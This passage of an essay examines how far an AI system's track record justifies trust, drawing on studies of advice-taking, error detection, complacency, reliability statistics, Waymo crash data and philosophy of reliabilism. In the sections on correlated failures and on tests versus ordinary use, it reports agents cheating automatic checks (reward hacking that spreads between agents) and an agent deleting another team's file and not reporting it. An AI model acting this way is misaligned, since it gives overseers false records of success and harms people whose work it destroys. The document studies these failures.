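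The last conversation was about a question the student had been very unsure of, so the figures for it are higher. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance, but 61% adopted the answer of a model that had been wrong all four times. With only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because a person can choose the other answer.

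Students who had the worst model were aware of its record, and later rated how often it had been wrong at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for the best model. The worst model's arguments still seem to have persuaded many of them. They were also about as likely to think it had made honest mistakes as to think someone had told it to mislead them, although the difference matters a great deal for what to expect from it next.

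This learning disappeared when people got no feedback. Jones and colleagues report that when people learned the correct answers, helpful models persuaded them 67% of the time and unhelpful models 21%. When people did not learn the answers, helpful models persuaded them 38% of the time and unhelpful models 48%. Without feedback, people could not reliably tell from five conversations that the model was always wrong.

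The fourth experiment compared language models with human advisers, again with feedback. People followed the models 83% of the time and the humans 65%. Having a perfect record, rather than being right half the time, made a bigger difference for the models than for the humans. This could mean either that success helped the models more or that mistakes hurt them more. The second explanation would fit the 2015 studies.

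### Which mistakes count

A person who learns that a system was wrong must still judge how likely it is to be wrong about other questions. A colleague who gets simple sums wrong will probably get hard ones wrong too, but language models can fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this as an information problem. A model may be very good on average but hard to use well, because users can't see in advance where it is reliable.

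In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to failures on easy tasks. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. People then stated the most they would pay to use it on a new diagram, knowing that a success would earn them 50 cents.

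People bid an average of 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If people cared only about expected earnings, these bids would imply that they expected success 54%, 48% and 42% of the time, although the tool had just succeeded 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. The low bids may reflect caution, or people's doubts about their own ability to write the description. But the implied expectation fell by only 12 percentage points while the tool's success rate fell by 40, so people didn't abandon the tool as they had abandoned the statistical model.

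Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger difference because two earlier studies found that people think a system is less accurate after it fails at something easy. However, the average bid can't show whether people learned the pattern. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, which might leave the average unchanged.

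The order of mistakes can matter too, because people who give up on a system stop learning about it. Suppose some users quit if either of the first two answers is wrong. A system that is right 90% of the time will lose 19% of them, and they will never see its later successes. Users whose first two answers are right continue and can still correct an expectation that is too high. Experiments can easily miss this effect. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) varied whether an image model with 60% accuracy made more of its mistakes early or late, but participants worked through a fixed set of images, so the study did not test whether early mistakes made people quit.

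Among the chatbot users Ryser and colleagues surveyed about fabricated answers, 49% said their trust hadn't changed, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Some who reported no change may have already expected mistakes. Others said they trusted the system for minor matters but not for important ones. This is more useful than a single level of trust, provided they do check the answers that matter.

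### Winning trust back

*Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) proposes that chatbots try to restore trust after a mistake by adapting their response to the context and the user's personality. It draws on research on human relationships, where a good apology or repair can even deepen trust. It also warns that offering no explanation can damage trust.

Restored trust may not be deserved. In the camouflage studies, knowing why the aid might err made people trust and rely on it more, even when this was unwarranted. An apology is much like a presentation cue, since a system can apologize well without becoming more accurate. An explanation is more useful if it tells people which cases to watch. A warning such as "I may miss soldiers in deep shadow" helps users tell good answers from bad, while a general admission that the system makes mistakes only makes the next one easier to forgive.

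### Mistakes that nobody notices

All of this learning depends on people finding out about mistakes. If they must spot the mistakes themselves, the error rate they experience is

experienced error rate = actual error rate × share of errors noticed.

Suppose 10% of a system's answers are wrong and the user catches 30% of those mistakes. Out of 100 answers, the user notices 3 mistakes and unknowingly accepts 7. The user sees an error rate of 3%, but about 7% of the 97 answers they accept are wrong.

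Fluent writing affects this record because it makes mistakes harder to catch. In the invented example below, a newer system makes fewer mistakes than an older one, but its mistakes are harder to notice.

| Per 1,000 answers | Wrong | Share noticed | Noticed | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, clumsy prose | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Newer system, fluent prose | 80 | 20% | 16 | 64 |

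The newer system makes a fifth fewer mistakes, but its users notice almost three quarters fewer. The evidence they have gives them good reason to trust it much more, and they accept more wrong answers than before. Presentation therefore influences even people who think they are judging a system purely by results.

People sometimes count a system's mistakes in its favour. Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with questions that most people get wrong. Participants who saw only the AI's answer were more confident when it was wrong than when it was right, and they decided faster (in about 53 seconds instead of 63). Anyone who judged the AI's answers for themselves would have counted many of its mistakes as successes.

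Unnoticed mistakes can also offset a tendency to overreact to the noticed ones. According to an earlier study that Yin and colleagues cite, failures affect trust more than successes do. Under the learning rule above, if failures get three times the weight of successes and a share s of the answers seem right, the expectation settles around

s / (s + 3 × (1 − s)).

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time. A person who sees every mistake will come to expect it to be right about 75% of the time. A person who notices only three in ten mistakes will think 97% of its answers are right and come to expect about 92%, which happens to be close to the true rate. The same person could therefore underrate a forecasting model because its mistakes are obvious and overrate a chatbot because its mistakes are harder to notice.

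### Complacency

People may also notice fewer mistakes because they have stopped looking for them. Researchers call this complacency, and it develops when a system has worked well. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* describes a related problem. When engineers automate most of a job, the operator is left with the parts that could not be automated, such as watching for failures and taking over when one occurs. Watching is exhausting, and an operator who no longer does the routine work loses the skills needed to take over. Bainbridge concluded that automation increases the amount of training operators need.

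As a system becomes more reliable, users get worse at catching its errors, because they have less practice and less reason to pay attention. This complacency can outweigh the improvement in the system. If the error rate falls from 10% to 6% but users go from catching 60% of errors to catching 20%, the share of answers that are wrong and go unnoticed rises from 4% to 4.8%.

A test commissioned by Anthropic suggests that people may catch few of a system's failures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent, Claude Code, which can edit files and run commands. The agent asked them to approve its actions, and in each session the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

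The decline is consistent with complacency, though testers with longer sessions may have differed in other ways. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. Anthropic published the result to argue for replacing manual approval with an automated check, which gave it an interest in finding that people approve carelessly.

### What users of a coding agent do

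Records of ordinary use can cover a far longer period than an experiment can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. At the time, the agent asked for approval of each action by default, but users could let it act without asking.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acted without asking | about 20% | over 40% |
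| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | about 9% |

The "newer" users had fewer than 50 sessions for the first figure and around 10 for the second. The 40% figure is for users with about 750 sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends as experienced users moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

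That may well be right, but both trends have other explanations. People who approve each action can refuse it beforehand, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. When Anthropic had its model sort interruptions by reason, it found that users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If those shares hold for experienced users, those users interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

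Some of the change may come from users leaving rather than learning. People who dislike an agent's work tend to stop using it, so users with 750 sessions are a selected group. Suppose 20 of 100 new users let the agent act without asking. If 18 of those 20 and 27 of the other 80 are still using it much later, the share who let it act without asking will have doubled to 40% without anyone changing their habits.

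Approval rates are equally hard to interpret. In August, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. It suggests that many people approve actions by reflex. But if only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%, and someone who never reads the requests will approve 100%. These rates are almost the same, which is why the planted commands were more informative.

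Usage logs record which actions people approved, but judging whether they should have approved them requires knowing what those actions did. Anthropic used a model to rate the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the figure doesn't measure how often approvals go wrong in general.

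Programmers also get better feedback than most AI users because they can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic notes that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work takes more effort. Trust could instead develop just as quickly on less evidence, since people who cannot see mistakes have little reason to lower it.

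## What a track record can establish

A short record leaves a model's accuracy uncertain, even for someone who notices every mistake and weighs each result correctly. In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, participants saw that a model had scored 80% on 20 cases. With 16 of 20 right, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. That range includes both of the accuracy figures participants had read, which were 60% for some and 90% for others.

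### How many successes it takes

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and one use doesn't affect the next. The chance that it gets through n uses without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is only 5%, a clean run of n uses would take a lot of luck for a system that fails this often. Statisticians then say that the run shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

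n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is close to 3/p when p is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Uses needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

If a system fails once along the way, the number of uses needed to establish a failure rate below one in 1,000 rises to about 4,740. Showing that a system is unreliable can take far fewer uses. If a system that supposedly fails once in 1,000 uses fails twice in its first 20, either the claim is wrong or an event with about a 1 in 5,000 chance has occurred.

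### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. A well-known requirement for civil airliners allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, so the requirement is less extreme than it sounds. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that nobody had a way to show that complex software is this dependable. By the formula above, showing it would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342 years with 1,000 copies running continuously.

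Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so those that remain cause failures only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

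Cheap computing has since made much longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up and scoring method are trustworthy. The limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit.

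### The driving record

Americans suffer roughly one road death per 100 million miles of driving, so a developer would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that a self-driving car is no worse. If the car caused 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, the developer would need about 27 billion miles to have an even chance of proving it. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates that demonstrating safety in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. The test fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to drive that far, so the paper concludes that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release.

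The largest record now comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from the differences Waymo published, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rates.

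| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

This is strong evidence about injuries and good evidence about serious injuries, but it can't yet settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 2.7 deaths over this distance, and a car that was no safer would have about a 7% chance of causing none. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

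According to Automotive Fleet, Paddock said in 2016 that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety. This was too pessimistic for injuries, because the improvement was so large. At the rates in the table, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes in 10 million miles and Waymo's cars about 7.

The company has an interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that US regulators require and publishes its data so that others can repeat the analysis. It also raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. More importantly, the comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so a sober and attentive driver would gain less. The human rates also cover only surface streets, in cities with hardly any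 snow.

Most of these miles came from running the taxi service, so they could not have justified starting it. Developers have to rely on other evidence at first. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, criticizes Kalra and Paddock for treating a car's mileage as the only thing known about it. Its writer prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had.

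The conclusion someone should draw from a track record can depend heavily on how much they trusted the system beforehand. Suppose a system either never fails or fails on average once in 1,000 uses, and it then works 1,000 times in a row. Someone who initially saw a 10% chance that it was faulty should now put that chance at about 4%, while someone who started at 50% should put it at about 27%.

### Which past cases count

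A track record applies to a future case only if that case resembles the past ones. But every case belongs to many groups with different records, and the data alone aren't enough to decide which group to use. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Waymo's cars, for example, had 82% fewer injury crashes overall, but the reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. It was 96% for collisions with other vehicles at intersections and 48% for front-to-rear collisions.

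A narrower group is more relevant but contains fewer cases. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious injuries, a 100% reduction compared with human drivers. But human drivers would have had only about 10 such crashes over the same distance, so the true reduction could be as low as 70%.

The problem is worse for language models, because it is hard to tell which of their tasks are alike. A beam that has held ten tonnes will hold nine, but software can work on one input and fail on another that looks almost the same. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam. The questions come in groups of four versions that differ only in details such as names or layout.

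In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models answered that version wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three versions in 11 of 324. Someone who had tried only those three would have seen an excellent record and no sign that the models would often fail the fourth. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any mistakes had them in just one version.

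People's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to how well a model will do. The types of question that people found hardest tended to be those on which models did best. Models almost always got logical deduction right, although people did worst on it, and they did badly at counting objects, which people find easy. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so such gaps are probably rarer in ordinary use.

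### Updates

A track record also covers only a particular version of a system. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, write that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its tools or the documents it searches change. These changes can happen without the user doing anything. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Anyone who kept recording results under the old name would have been mixing in results from a different model.

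Most updates are probably improvements, but an update that improves a system on average can still make it worse at some tasks. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to the harm it can do. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to observe the software running for a long time afterwards without a failure.

Few users can observe a system for long enough to establish that it rarely fails. Someone who uses a system 20 times a day needs 150 days without a failure to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the developer replaces the model every three months, the user can't reach 150 days without counting some of the old model's record.

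How much of a track record to count is a matter of judgement. Waymo combines the miles from all its software and hardware versions because separating them would leave too few for each. The combined record is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but it is weaker evidence of whether the latest version is as good as earlier ones, although most of the miles are recent. Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes at about 170 million miles and a 94% reduction at 220 million in its June 2026 report. Because these totals are cumulative, a recent decline in safety would be slow to appear.

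Changing a model's settings can matter as much as moving to a new version. On simple mathematical and rule-following tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon was right every time on 97.5% of question groups when it reasoned at length, but on only 55% when it reasoned briefly.

### Failures that happen together

The formula assumes that each use is an independent trial. If researchers ask a model 300 questions ten times each, they have 3,000 results, but the repetitions add nothing if the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong. A perfect score then shows a failure rate below 1 in 100, not below 1 in 1,000.

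In Kelly and colleagues' test, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right. Asking again can reveal mistakes that a model makes only some of the time, but not those it makes every time.

The same problem affects systems that check each other. If two independent checkers each miss 5% of errors, both will miss only 0.25%. If they are copies of one model and miss the same errors, the second check catches nothing new. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn against multiplying their failure rates. Using different systems helps, though perhaps less than expected, given the 15 models that failed the same question.

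A record of agents working separately would be a poor guide to how they behave in a team, because agents can pick up bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that could cheat on a task by passing an automatic check without doing the work. Agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

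Shared faults also change how much harm a given failure rate does. If 10,000 doctors each make a mistake in 1% of cases, their mistakes are mostly different, and colleagues can catch some of them. If all 10,000 use the same model, it may make the same mistake for every patient with a particular condition.

### Missing and mistaken entries

Individual users miss many mistakes, and so do organizations that look for them systematically. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, used a language model to search for cheating in its tests and treats the results as a lower limit. NIST, the US standards agency, also warns that its search may have missed cases. If a detector catches a share d of failures, a clean record must be 1/d times as long as with perfect detection to support the same upper limit on the failure rate. For example, if the detector misses half the failures, 2,995 uses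 without a recorded failure show only that the rate is below about 1 in 500. Making this correction requires knowing d.

Incident reports are useful for learning how AI agents fail, but they don't show how often, because they record failures and not successes. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving AI agents, taken from public posts. If they came from ten million tasks, that would be about one report per 2,800 tasks. If they came from ten billion, it would be about one per 2.8 million.

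The scoring may also be wrong. Researchers later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one widely used test of customer-service agents. On such a task, an agent can lose marks for a correct answer or gain marks it doesn't deserve, for instance by finding the solution somewhere it was not supposed to look. These errors limit what even a very large test can establish. If the scorer wrongly passes a bad answer once in 1,000 times, a million passes can't show that bad answers occur less than once in a million.

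### Tests and ordinary use

A system's test results predict its performance in ordinary use only if it behaves the same way in both settings. The tasks and incentives may differ between them, and the system may have learned to pass a test without doing what the test is meant to measure.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Someone who checked only the free space would have counted the run as a success. Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

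A good record for accuracy does not guarantee a good one for honesty. On Kelly and colleagues' questions, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon were almost equally accurate, at 97.3% and 96.8%. In Gray Swan's test, GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

The low figures are encouraging, but the test has only 25 scenarios. If a model behaves much the same way each time a scenario is run, repeating it adds little evidence. A model that cheated in none of the 25 could still cheat in 11% of similar scenarios.

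### Long tasks

Small failure rates add up when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and any failure ruins the result, the chance of completing 100 independent steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete the whole task 95% of the time, the system can fail only about once in 1,950 steps.

Agents can do better than this if they notice their mistakes. If they correct nine out of ten before any harm is done, the chance of success rises from 37% to 90%. Mistakes also tend to cluster. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model would get all 16 answers right when it tried each of the four versions of a question four times. The third column shows how often this would happen if every mistake were independent, based on their single-try figures.

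| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times, if independent | Right all 16 times, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged only 86% when they had to be right on every try at a question. Independent mistakes would have caused a much larger drop, but the models made most of their mistakes on a few questions. This pattern helps someone who gives a system the same kind of job every day and can learn where it fails, but it helps less with a long project, where each new step may be one of the few that the system gets wrong.

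### Consistency apart from accuracy

Two systems can succeed equally often and still differ in how far people can rely on them. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each task, while another always succeeds on 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other ten. Only the second agent's errors are systematic in Schemmer and colleagues' sense, so only its users can learn which tasks to do themselves.

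Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose 12 measures that separate such differences from average accuracy. Their measure of consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2s − 1)²,

where s is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first agent above scores 0.64 and the second scores 1. (An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.)

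Other measures cover robustness, which is how well the agent handles rephrased instructions or faulty tools, and predictability, which is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

One study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline tasks without known errors. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Newer models were better at estimating their average success rate, but on the research tasks they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

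These results come from two sets of tasks and don't include the latest models. Kelly and colleagues' figures suggest that some developers have since made progress. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, single-try accuracy rose only from 96.8% to 97.8%, but the share of question groups with 16 right answers in a row rose from 83% to 92%. Part of that gain comes from the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes will more often get all 16 right.

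### Where a record is good evidence

A track record works best for frequent, similar tasks whose results someone can score. Suppose a company uses a model to copy amounts from invoices. If staff check 299 randomly chosen invoices and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The same number of checks is enough whether the company handles 10,000 invoices or ten million, and staff can repeat them in a few days after an update. Because the sample is random, the checked invoices should resemble the rest as long as the mix of invoices doesn't change.

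Whether 1% is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong amount costs $20 to correct, the company can expect to lose at most about 20 cents per invoice. The same evidence would be far too weak for a system that sets radiation doses, where a single mistake could kill someone. A useful record for that system would cover smaller failures that happen often enough to measure, such as doses that a physicist had to correct. That record helps only if the small failures have the same causes as the fatal ones.

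A track record is least useful when the task is new or nobody can tell how it turned out. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change careers may never know if the advice was good, because they will only see the path they took. They could also learn almost nothing about the quality of that advice from the chatbot's years of good answers about spelling and train times.

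## Whether reliability is enough without understanding

A company that finds no mistakes in a large random sample of invoices learns a good deal about its model's error rate without learning how the model reads them. This hardly matters for invoices, but philosophers disagree about whether it matters when a system diagnoses patients or scores defendants and nobody can follow how it reached its answer.

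### The case for reliability

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) starts from computer simulations, which run through far more steps than any person could check. If scientists had to check every step, they would have no grounds for believing the results of any large simulation. Durán and Formanek therefore turn to reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the person who holds it understands the process. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. One good cup may be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too.

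Their version, computational reliabilism, says that researchers may believe a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable. Unlike Goldman, they also expect anyone who calls a method reliable to give reasons, and they name four sources:

- *Verification and validation*: checking that the program solves its mathematical model correctly and that its results match measurements.
- *Robustness analysis*: seeing whether differently built models give the same result.
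- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations*: whether the program's methods have worked before.
- *Expert knowledge*: the competence of the people who build and run the program.

A track record is therefore only part of the evidence, and the sources of that evidence need support of their own. For example, a simulation that starts from random positions is only as reliable as its random number generator, and someone has to vouch for the tests of that generator. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of support ends.

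*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the indicators into three types: technical performance, connection with established science, and acceptance by a community after debate and replication. Nobody has worked out how to weigh them. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) warn of a "tyranny of the few", in which the judgment depends on the few indicators that happen to be available.

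The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still not sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London concludes that doctors should judge a medical AI by careful tests of its accuracy and use it only for the tasks it was tested on.

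The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas most tests of AI measure how often its answers match a set of labels. London therefore asks for trials of AI that measure how patients fare. A developer can also replace a model overnight, while aspirin stays the same from year to year.

London called a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because less accurate systems harm patients. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that the lethal prejudice may instead be a preference for accurate but opaque systems, since patients benefit only if doctors make good use of the output. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. If an opaque system is right 92% of the time, but doctors follow it in only a random half of their cases, they will be right 86%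 of the time overall. If an interpretable system is right 90% of the time, and doctors follow it in a random 90% of their cases, they will be right 89% of the time. Whether doctors use a system more, and better, when they understand it is an empirical question, and the experiments with explanations gave mixed results.

### Why a high score may not be enough

Durán's main example of an accurate system that nobody should believe is a program Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It correctly classified about 95% of some 1,850 identity photographs. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán objects that criminality depends on laws and social conditions, which the program ignores.

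The program's record is also weaker than it looks. About 39% of the photographs showed convicted or wanted people, but in a population where only 1% are criminals, a program that correctly classified 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else would be wrong in about five of every six cases it flagged. A reliabilist could reject the program for that reason alone.

A program that stayed accurate wherever people used it would be a harder case. Durán's demand for a connection with established science would still rule it out if it lacked that connection, so the demand seems to be more than an indicator of reliability. Anyone who accepts the demand accepts that some understanding is necessary, even if only of whether the features a system uses could be relevant to the answer.

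### The average and the single case

Critics also object that a system's average reliability does not show whether it is right in a particular case. Durán and Pozzi imagine a generally reliable diagnostic system that wrongly classifies one cancer patient as healthy. The system still counts as reliable, but doctors must decide whether to keep using it.

A system's track record does tell a doctor something about an individual patient. If the system is right about 99 patients in 100, and the doctor knows of nothing that sets this patient apart, the best estimate is that it has a 99% chance of being right about this patient too. The same is true of a human specialist's record. The objection is stronger when something does set the patient apart. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but Durán reports that in South Korea and Denmark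 only a fraction of its output matched local doctors' judgement.

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) applies reliabilism to the doctor and the AI together. If the pair follows a fixed procedure and has repeatedly made fewer errors than either would alone, patients and regulators have some reason to accept the procedure's results. Ferrario and colleagues treat this as one indicator among several, because a bad doctor and a bad AI could meet the standard by making slightly fewer errors together, and a good average can hide poor results for some groups of patients.

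They also acknowledge that anyone who calculates these error rates must already know the right answers. The record may therefore reassure a patient about the procedure, but the doctor needs evidence from the case itself to decide whether to follow the AI this time.

### Reasons that people can contest

People who are refused parole or a loan often want to know why, and they can't learn that from a program's good average accuracy. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information. If staff make a mistake on 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

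COMPAS could have a good record despite these mistakes, but the record would not help a prisoner whose form contains one. To contest the score, the prisoner has to see what the staff entered. To find out whether the mistake changed the score, they also have to know how the program used it. Reasons are useful even when a decision is correct, because a rejected applicant can learn from them what to change.

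However, the reasons have to be faithful to the model. An explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, since if it matched perfectly people could discard the original. The imitation can also match the original's predictions while relying on different factors. Age and criminal history correlate with race in US data, so an explanation based on race might closely match the predictions of a model that uses age and criminal history but not race. A defendant who relied on that explanation would challenge the model for using race when it had not.

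### Using models that people can read

Rudin proposes using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions in the first place. People can read such a model directly, for instance as a short list of if-then rules, so it needs no separate explanation.

The usual defence of opaque models is that they are more accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, at least for data that come as tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more by reading the models and correcting the data. COMPAS predicts new arrests no better than three rules about such things as age and the number of past crimes. (Neither is very accurate. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid put COMPAS at about 65% in 2018, which would make it reliable if being right most of the time were enough.)

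*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin wrote with David Carlson, recommends always aiming for an interpretable model "that is as accurate as the black box". With that condition, the proposal hardly conflicts with reliabilism, because someone with two equally reliable models loses nothing by choosing the interpretable one. Rudin and London disagree in practice only where the opaque model performs better. In 2018 Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes use that required an opaque model.

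Nobody has a readable model that performs nearly as well as the leading chatbots at open-ended language work, so Rudin's advice doesn't affect most chatbot use. But it does apply to a court or bank considering using a chatbot to score people, since a few rules might score them as well.

### Trusting and merely relying

A system's track record shows what it has done, which may differ from what its users want it to do. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating was accurate because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. But using it to decide which patients to send home would have endangered those with asthma. London sees this as a reason to test a system for its exact intended use. It is also a reason to examine how a system works, because the network's accuracy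 gave no sign of the problem.

Purpose also matters when the people behind a system have interests of their own. Many philosophers distinguish trusting from merely relying. Annette Baier, who made the distinction influential in 1986, gave the example of Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them the way a friend does by revealing a secret. Kara, writing about trust in technology, says that a machine can fail, "but it can't betray us".

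Durán and Pozzi use the term "extra factor" for what separates trust from reliance, and philosophers disagree about what it is. Some say it is goodwill towards the person who trusts, and others say it is a duty to that person. AI systems have neither, so on both views nobody can trust one. On a third view, trusting someone only means judging that they will probably do what one expects. This view is close to Lee and See's definition, and machines can meet its standard, but critics reply that it describes mere reliance.

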